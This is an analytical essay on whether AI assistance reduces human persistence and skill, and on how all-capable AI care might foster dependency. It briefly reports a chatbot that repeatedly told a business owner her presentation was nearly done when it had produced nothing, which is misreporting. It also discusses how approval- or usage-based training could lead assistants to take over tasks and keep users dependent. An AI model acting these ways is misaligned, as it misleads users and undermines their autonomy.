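An exam score doesn't show whether a student tried and failed or hardly tried. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both persistence and performance in three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online.

In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems. About half of them had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar, which already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" to get the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. People could skip problems or answer incorrectly without penalty. The second experiment was an improved version of the first, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

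These are the results for the final three problems. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | AI earlier | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2. Fractions | AI earlier | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3. Reading | AI earlier | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

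In all three experiments, people who had used AI solved fewer problems, and skipping accounted for about half the difference. This suggests that they were both less willing to try and less successful when they did. But effort and skill are hard to separate completely, because people also skip problems they can't do.

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak solvers remained among the AI users. The second experiment fixed this by testing people before the AI was available. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be chance (p = 0.24). The evidence on willingness to try therefore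 comes mainly from the reading experiment, which had 168 people after exclusions.

Liu and colleagues then asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

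People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. Those who ignored the AI solved 89% of the problems, while the control group solved 77%, even though both had worked alone. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, although the groups had done about equally well on the short test beforehand. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been the least interested in fractions. An experiment that randomly assigned people to an AI that gives answers or one that gives only hints would show whether the type of help makes the difference.

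Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. An AI that finishes a problem in seconds may change how long people think a problem should take, which makes their own work feel slow. People who never struggle with a problem alone may also not find out what they are capable of. Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness suggests that part of the difference between the groups came from the control group becoming more willing to work, because their effort brought success and made further effort less unpleasant.

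Losing the AI may also have annoyed people. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the control group a sidebar and then removing it too. But that sidebar contained only solutions people had already seen, so they had little reason to miss it.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Nobody knows whether these people would still have given up more easily the next day, though in dogs the helplessness caused by one session had mostly gone within 48 hours. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who used AI for coursework did worse over a longer period, so at least the loss of learning can last.

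### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

Unlike students and online volunteers, who may never have been good at the task, experienced doctors have a skill to lose. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes them. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

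According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

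The examinations were not assigned at random, so other explanations are possible. The two periods fell at different times of year, and detection may have been changing anyway. The patients may also have differed. For example, if staff tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the examinations without it would have found fewer even if the doctors' skill had not changed. The analysis adjusted for some differences, but could only adjust for what the centres had recorded.

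*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. The study counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
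| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was reliably better or worse than before. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps less often than at the start and three found them more often.

This doesn't refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, which suggests that they weren't relying on it much and so were unlikely to lose skill by using it. The inexperienced doctors had typically been in the study for almost a year and a half longer by the last phase, and this extra practice could have hidden a loss.

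Pedersen and colleagues point out another difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the decline may be temporary, and cite a study by Troya and others in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, they might have looked less thoroughly without it. They could recover from that change in how they searched much faster than from a loss of skill.

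### How assistants respond to a user's own attempts

Baltes's observers recorded what carers did after residents managed alone and after residents needed help. Nobody seems to have applied Baltes's sequential analysis to conversations with AI, but researchers have tested parts of the same question.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 AI models on six kinds of behaviour that support people's ability to direct their own lives. In the Encourage Learning test, a simulated user asks for guidance on a problem but says she doesn't want the answer. Another AI model marks the reply out of ten. It deducts seven points for giving the answer, which leaves at most three, five for giving a method that needs no thought from the user, and four for asking no guiding questions.

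For example, a simulated statistics student wanted to know why a measure of fit kept falling as she added variables to her model. An AI that suggested she add random variables to a small dataset and watch what happened got full marks, while another that explained the reason outright got none.

The average score was 33.5%. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, with 62%, and GPT-5 was the best of OpenAI's models, with 43%. The models typically gave a detailed explanation and then stated the answer. This is like an aide hearing a resident say that she wants to dress herself, talking her through the first button and then doing up the rest for her.

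The comparison has limits. Another AI wrote the questions, each conversation consisted of one message and one reply, and companies have since released newer models. AI judges also agreed with one another less on this behaviour than on the others. More importantly, Sturgeon and colleagues tested only users who asked not to be told. To repeat what Baltes did, researchers would need to compare how often an assistant takes over after a user has tried with how often it does so when she hasn't.

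Part of the independence-ignore script is built into chatbots. A chatbot replies only to messages, so someone who writes a letter by herself gets no response. She can paste in the letter and ask for comments, but that is a request for help.

### Dependence in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. The severe form of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

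The third category is the closest to what Baltes studied. Most often, Claude wrote a complete message that the user seemed to send unchanged. Some people asked what to write to a romantic partner, sent Claude's words, and came back for the next message, continuing for 50 or 100 exchanges. Sharma and colleagues found signs in about one conversation in 5,600 that someone had acted against her own values, such as regret over a message that didn't sound like her.

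They also found 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude. In the severe cases, people asked Claude about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching the message limit. About a quarter of the reliant users seemed to have no working support from other people. Many may have turned to Claude because they were already struggling, and an analysis of single conversations can't show whether using it made them less able to cope.

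The classifier was also a Claude model. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a one-level difference can be quite a large disagreement.

Users' ratings may give developers a reason to keep assistants this way. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which people had acted on Claude's words and regretted it got one less often than average. If a company trains its assistant on immediate approval, users may teach it to take over, just as compliant residents give aides no reason to stop. However, Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's models of user preference and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such replies.

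### Feeling more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used diaries, interviews and visits to study 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who use AI every day. They most often reported the opposite of helplessness, saying that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. One woman credited it with better pay and more respect from her colleagues, and a father said he could now judge the specialists who treated his autistic son.

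Many of the same people worried about what they were losing. Travis, an American who used AI to analyse data, caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and made himself do it in his head. Valerie, in Singapore, enjoyed the two-hour lunches that AI made possible but didn't want to become too reliant on it. These worries didn't lead people to plan to use AI less.

Both reports could be accurate, because a person can have more control over her career while getting worse at arithmetic. But the Turkish students show that people can misjudge what they have learned with AI, and Beacock and colleagues didn't test anyone's abilities. They also recruited only daily AI users, which leaves out people who had tried it and stopped. Several of the researchers worked at Google, which sells AI systems.

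In one case, a business owner named Rhonda asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. The chatbot told her several times that it was nearly done, but ten hours before the meeting it had produced nothing. Rhonda made the presentation herself and went on using AI.

### Lost skill, lost willingness and delegation

Someone who has stopped doing a task because an AI does it may have lost the skill, lost the willingness to try, or found a better use for her time. A researcher could tell these apart by removing the AI and giving her a good reason to do the task.

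| | What happens without the AI | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | She tries, but does worse than she used to | Neither helplessness nor learned dependency |
| Lost willingness | She could do it, but gives up or doesn't start | Learned dependency, if she stopped because asking reliably brought help |
| Sensible delegation | She does it about as well as before | Neither |

None of the studies shows learned helplessness, which requires a lack of control. Liu and colleagues' participants had a lot of control, because the AI answered whenever they asked. Solving fractions in a paid online study is also unlikely to cause the prolonged distress that the 2016 revision of the theory requires. Some of Claude's most reliant users were in severe distress, but they kept asking for help, which doesn't fit helplessness.

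The skipped problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments look more like learned dependency. People had found that asking the AI worked, and then tried less when they couldn't ask. But a quarter of an hour is a short time to learn dependence, and those who gave up had little to gain from carrying on, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. The users who relied on Claude fit the description better, since they asked repeatedly and seemed to stop using their own judgement, though nobody measured how they had managed before relying on it.

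The Turkish students scored lower mainly because they hadn't learned a skill. The Polish doctors may have lost some skill or just searched less carefully, and we can't tell which from the available figures.

Handing over a task is often reasonable, as Baltes argued about dressing. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS hasn't been disempowered. That holds as long as the GPS works and she doesn't need the old skill for anything else she values.

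As with the jigsaw puzzle, offering help during the final test could distinguish dependence from helplessness. Charging a few cents for each answer would show who pays for help with problems they could solve themselves. Giving another group the same answers during practice, without their asking, would show whether requesting the help matters. Liu and colleagues' experiments had no such group.

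## What the findings predict for people cared for by all-capable AI

The AI systems in those studies did one part of a person's work, such as solving fraction problems or marking polyps on a screen, and people did everything else themselves. An all-capable AI could take over the rest too.

### Enfeeblement

Writers on AI usually call this prospect "enfeeblement", a term from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) summarises Russell's worry that, as machines take over more work, people will gradually lose the knowledge needed to maintain their civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". The notes to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode with Russell describe people becoming "lazy children tended to by machines" who are not developed enough to know what they want. Russell thinks the remedy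 has to be partly cultural, with people continuing to value autonomy and ability.

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues warned that people in an automated economy could be well provided for and still become enfeebled. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which each decision to delegate makes it slightly harder to act alone, so people delegate more. It also uses the term "societal helplessness" for lost skill and dependence, which is a looser sense of helplessness than the one psychologists use.

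In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related danger, which they called gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that this reason weakens as AI replaces both. Their argument is about institutions, so it could be right even if people stayed as energetic as they are now.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, builds on that thesis but imagines an AI that does act in people's interests. Krook compares life under its care to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian make someone's decisions. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years while still touring the world. Krook's psychological evidence comes from studies of lost skills and from surveys, including one of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But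 his conclusion also depends on an assumption he states at the start, that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy, which is a moral premise that no experiment could establish.

Rousse thinks Russell's account leaves out the worst danger, which is that people might stop caring about anything. He describes caring as a set of skills that need practice, such as letting something unexpected move you, putting a vague concern into words, and committing yourself without a guarantee. An AI that drafts every letter and always picks the best option removes the occasions for practising them. Rousse relies on philosophy and on Alison Gopnik's work on caregiving, not on experiments. The helplessness experiments could hardly address whether people might stop caring, because a shocked rat always wants the shock to stop and a hungry one always wants food.

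Neither Krook nor Rousse draws on the helplessness experiments or the nursing-home observations. Those findings support more specific predictions, which depend on how the AI helps.

### Three kinds of care

A woman called Ruth wants a particular dinner at seven. She can do nothing, ask the AI for it, or try to cook it herself. The table gives invented probabilities that she gets that dinner. Whichever she does, the AI makes sure she has something to eat.

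| Kind of care | Ruth does nothing | Ruth asks | Ruth tries to cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI anticipates every need | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The AI serves on request | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The AI supports her own attempts | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The anticipating AI has worked out what Ruth wants for dinner and brings it regardless of what she does. She has no control over what she eats, although it is nearly always what she would have chosen.

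The AI that serves on request waits until Ruth asks for dinner, and asking raises her probability of getting it by 0.90 compared with doing nothing. Trying to cook doesn't raise the probability, because her home was built around the AI and has no kitchen a person could use. If it had one, she could also get dinner by cooking, but more slowly and probably with worse results.

The third AI provides function-focused care, though the person it cares for may not be frail. It does the shopping, talks her through the recipe and takes over if the oil catches fire. When she only asks for dinner, it usually invites her to start cooking, so asking raises the probability by just 0.15, while trying raises it by 0.85.

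A real system would probably combine help that people request with help that they don't. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, retells E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small rooms and a Machine looks after them. When the main character, Vashti, is too hot or can't think of a word, she looks up which button to press. But when she tells her son on a video call that she feels unwell, a medical apparatus drops from the ceiling and treats her before she asks for help.

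Anticipating care would also be hard to make completely independent of what people do, because the AI has to learn their tastes somehow. Christian describes inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a system watches people and infers what they are trying to achieve. If Ruth leaves her soup on Monday and gets no more soup that month, her behaviour has affected her dinners. She may never notice, because she didn't intend the effect and it came late. Helpless rats missed the connection between their behaviour and its effect when the delay was only one second.

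### What each line of research predicts

| | Anticipates needs | Serves on request | Supports attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theory | Helplessness | Little or no helplessness | No helplessness |
| 2016 revision | No passivity while life is comfortable, but no protection against later hardship | Protection, if requests end something unpleasant and don't become a habit | Protection, if some of the difficulties are unpleasant |
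| Free-reward studies | Perhaps slower learning; unused skills | No slower learning, but little reward for effort | More willingness to make an effort |
| Baltes's scripts | Little reward for dependence | Strong learned dependency | Continued independence |
| Do they agree? | No: predictions range from helplessness to little harm | No: nearly harmless in the first row, the worst kind in the fourth | Yes |

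The original theory treated uncontrollable good events, such as dinner arriving, the same way as uncontrollable shocks. It therefore predicts that Ruth would stop trying under anticipating care, and would be slow to notice when her actions did work. It gives much less reason to worry about care on request, because her requests get results all day. At most, she might come to expect that cooking is pointless.

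Under the 2016 revision, comfort shouldn't make anyone passive. But if an AI removes every discomfort before Ruth feels it, she never learns that she can control discomfort, so she may miss the kind of experience that Baratta and colleagues think immunization requires.

The revision is surprisingly favourable to care on request. Turning a small wheel takes about as little effort as asking for help, yet it protected male rats against the effects of a later defeat. Getting an AI to stop a toothache might protect Ruth similarly. But the rats were protected only through goal-directed learning. Someone who has made the same request ten thousand times is probably no longer paying attention to whether it works, so making it may not protect them.

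The free-reward studies give weaker guidance. They suggest, but don't establish, that care given before Ruth asks might slow her later learning. Care on request is more like earning food, although asking takes almost no effort. If Eisenberger is right that people come to mind effort less when it brings rewards, asking should do little to make Ruth more industrious, and cooking with the third AI should do much more.

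Baltes's scripts lead to almost the opposite ranking from the original theory. An anticipating AI gives Ruth the same help whether she spends the day digging her garden or sitting idle, so it doesn't reward idleness. She may still go along with all that help, as many of Baltes's residents did. An AI that serves on request is much closer to the nursing home, because it responds every time she asks for help but not when she manages alone.

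The original theory and Baltes's account could both be right, because they concern different problems. Anticipating care might lead Ruth to stop trying to affect what happens to her, while care on request might lead her to keep trying, but only by asking. We should give less weight to the two accounts' agreement about the third kind of care, because we defined it as care in which her own efforts work.

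### The argument from care to helplessness

Someone who fears that kind care will make people helpless could argue as follows:

1. A benevolent, all-capable AI would secure nearly everything people want, whatever they did.
2. If people get the same things whatever they do, they learn that their actions make no difference.
3. People who have learned this stop trying, and are slow to notice when trying would work, even outside the AI's care.
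4. So people in the care of such an AI would become helpless.

The first premise describes only an AI that anticipates people's needs. When an AI provides care on request, what people get depends heavily on what they do, and under the definition of control, asking for dinner counts as much as cooking it. Even an anticipating AI might obey if Ruth told it to leave her dinner to her, which would let her decide how much control to have. People also want some things that no one else can supply. If Ruth wants to climb a hill, an AI can't do that for her by carrying her to the top.

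The second premise relies on the free-reward studies, whose evidence is mixed, and Job's comparison with a full food cup gives it little support. People can also explain their situation to themselves. If Ruth thinks her dinner comes because the AI is quick and generous, she has no reason to expect her own efforts to fail elsewhere. If she thinks the AI will always do everything better than she can, her belief is lasting and general, the kind Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale expected to spread helplessness. She still has no reason to see this as a personal failing, because her neighbours can't match the AI either.

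The third premise is strongly supported only for unpleasant events, and the 2016 revision gives no reason to think it holds for comfortable people. Even Job's yoked rats, which learned more slowly, ran as fast as the others.

The argument therefore fails for care that people welcome, but it is much stronger for care that overrules them. Krook imagines a self-driving car that won't take its owner to a best friend's birthday because the weather is dangerous. Each refusal might be sensible, but years of refusals that the owner couldn't appeal would combine distress with a lack of control, as inescapable shock does. Spears told the judge that she wanted her life back, which is good evidence of how it feels when a guardian overrides your wishes, but much weaker evidence of how people would feel if an AI did what they wanted.

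A more modest conclusion still holds for welcome care. People may stop doing things because they have no reason to do them, and lose skills they no longer use. They may also meet their first serious hardship without ever having overcome a smaller one. None of this requires them to believe that trying is useless. Ruth could know that she can cook and still see no reason to, so showing people that their actions work wouldn't help much.

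### Adults who had control first, and people born into care

An adult who entered such care at 40 would already have decades of experience of control. Rats that had control in adolescence were still protected in adulthood, but nobody knows whether similar protection lasts for decades in people. The residents who had benefited from Schulz's student visits declined after the visits ended, despite their long lives.

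Adults would also know what they used to enjoy doing. Trained rats mostly kept working for food they could have had for free, and a retired carpenter may well keep making chairs that nobody needs. But enjoyment would preserve only skills that people practise as hobbies, such as carpentry and cooking, and not those that hardly anyone practises for pleasure, such as maintaining a sewage works.

For children born into such care, the evidence is more worrying, but there is less of it. Experiments with cage-raised dogs and infant monkeys suggest that having control early in life matters, and the monkeys had control over pleasant things. An AI that soothed a baby before she cried and moved every toy within reach before she stretched for it would give her fewer chances to learn that she can make things happen.

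An all-capable AI couldn't remove all of a child's chances to control things, since a baby who kicks off her blanket has controlled the blanket. Other children would also refuse to do what she wanted, however accommodating the AI was. But she might lack practice with difficult or unpleasant things that she can still change.

A child cared for by all-capable AI might also never acquire skills that an adult would only lose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that workers who learn a task with AI agents may never develop the basic skills needed to take over when the automation fails. Children could similarly grow up able to learn many things but have no reason to start, like the rats that had no need to find out what a food lever did.

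*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for cases where people want to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it alone, and deny or discount the loss. It distinguishes this from sensible delegation, where people keep the ability or recognise what they gave up. The definition doesn't quite fit someone born into AI care, because she can't lose a skill she never had. She also has no earlier life for comparison, so her satisfaction is weaker evidence that the care is good for her than it would be for someone who entered it as an adult.

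Christian points out that caring for a child often means refusing what she asks for, and Russell has said that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as parents at some point stop tying their child's shoelaces. This is harder to apply to adults, because a parent has authority over a young child that an AI doesn't obviously have over an adult. An adult should therefore be able to choose whether her AI insists that she try a task herself before it helps. If the AI made that choice for her, it would take away some of the control that this kind of care is meant to preserve.

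### If the care fails or stops

If the AI suddenly stopped working, the original theory predicts that people whose needs it had anticipated would hardly try to do anything. The 2016 revision predicts that they would start out active, as an untreated rat does when a shock begins, and become passive only if the hardship continued and nothing they did helped. People who were used to asking for care would probably keep asking for a while. Those who had once cooked and mended things might then go back to it, as pigeons went back to pecking a dot when free food stopped. People the AI had cared for since birth would have no old skills to return to.

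Even very active people would be in trouble if nobody remembered how to grow food or run a power station. Russell's image of the cruise ship illustrates this danger, which doesn't depend on helplessness. Margondai and colleagues accept that people usually relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, but argue that the delay is still dangerous because people need the skill at the moment the system fails. For example, a pilot who needs a month of practice to become competent again can't get it during a flight.

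Margondai and colleagues base their theory on research into motivation, fading skills and automation, and acknowledge that it is untested. They predict that people's unaided performance will hold up fairly well until they have delegated a certain amount, and then drop sharply. A steady decline would be evidence against the theory. Researchers would have to track individuals to test this, because a group's average would decline smoothly if each person's performance dropped suddenly but at a different time.

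Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical version of the same fear. Their main equation describes how a person's or a society's capability changes over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks handed to AI. The first term is learning, which happens at rate α and only on tasks people still do themselves. The second term is forgetting, which happens at rate β. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows learning even when H is 0.

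If people delegate everything, D is 1, learning stops, and capability halves every 0.69/β. Park and colleagues estimate β at 0.02 per week for endoscopists, which would halve their skill in about 35 weeks. For airline pilots they estimate 0.002 per month, which gives about 29 years. With estimates this far apart, we can say little about how long a society under AI care would stay competent. Each estimate also comes from a single measured decline, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the model to one decline can't test it. They also fit it to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but with internet use as a proxy for delegation, and many other things changed in those countries over the same two decades.

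Park and colleagues conclude that someone whose capability has fallen to zero would take extremely long to recover even without the AI, on a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α. But this reflects only the slow start of recovery, before learning speeds up. Solving the equation with D at 0 shows that capability reaches one half after about 4.6/α, roughly 20 times sooner. The equation is also the same for a person who has lost a skill and one who never had it, so if nobody could recover from zero in a reasonable time, no child could learn the skill.

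In a second equation, people delegate more whenever the AI is more capable than they are. An all-capable AI is practically always more capable, so delegation in the model rises until it is complete. The model doesn't account for people who prefer to do some things themselves, such as a carpenter who prefers making his own chairs.

The simulations suggest two precautions. Doing 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline, and periodic AI failures raised capability 2.7-fold. But the helplessness experiments suggest that the effect of an outage depends on whether people can deal with it. If they can, they gain experience of controlling something unpleasant, which may protect them later. An outage that leaves them cold and hungry for weeks, whatever they try, is much more like inescapable shock. Deliberate outages would have to stay within what people could manage,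 which might be very little at first for people born into AI care.

### How AI care would differ from a nursing home

The nursing-home findings may not carry over, because several causes of the dependency-support script needn't apply to an AI. A busy aide can't wait while a resident does up her own buttons, but an all-capable AI could wait as long as she needs. It could also know exactly which buttons she can manage, so it needn't underestimate her and take over. Most people in its care wouldn't be frail, so if they became dependent, they could regain more ability than nursing-home residents could, as long as they hadn't gone without practice for too long.

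In the homes Baltes studied, residents got company mainly when they let someone help them. Under AI care, other people could have far more free time, and Ruth's friends could visit her because they like her. But people also meet because they need things from one another, and an AI that met every need would remove many of those occasions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that people may withdraw from human relationships into more immediately satisfying ones with AI, though this is conjecture. Whether people enjoy an AI's company, and whether it would keep them company when they needed no help, would probably determine how much its attention rewards dependence.

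The incentives could still be bad, because training on immediate approval might teach an all-capable AI, like today's assistants, to take over tasks that people could do themselves. In the usual method, which Christian describes, people choose the better of two answers, and the system learns to produce answers that people will rate highly. Someone given a finished dinner is likely to be pleased right away, but someone who spends an hour learning to make a sauce may be glad of it a year later, too late for her rating to affect the training.

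Paying a carer for help given can go wrong in much the same way. Christian describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, then found that she was forcing him to drink water to earn more. An AI rewarded for how much people use it would have a similar incentive to keep them needing it. Margondai and colleagues observe that many AI products, unlike the calculator, are designed to maximise the time people spend using them.

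Young adults who feel dependent on chatbots already describe something like this. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), some participants said they turned to AI before thinking about a problem themselves, and suspected that its tendency to validate them contributed to their dependence. One had begun to wonder whether their skills had ever been real. These are the participants' own impressions, and nobody tested whether their abilities had declined.

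There is better evidence that people may resist an AI that makes them do some of the work. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often, but found the designs more effort to use and liked them less. If Ruth reacted the same way, a company that offered her all three kinds of care and kept the one she rated highest might well drop the one that let her cook.
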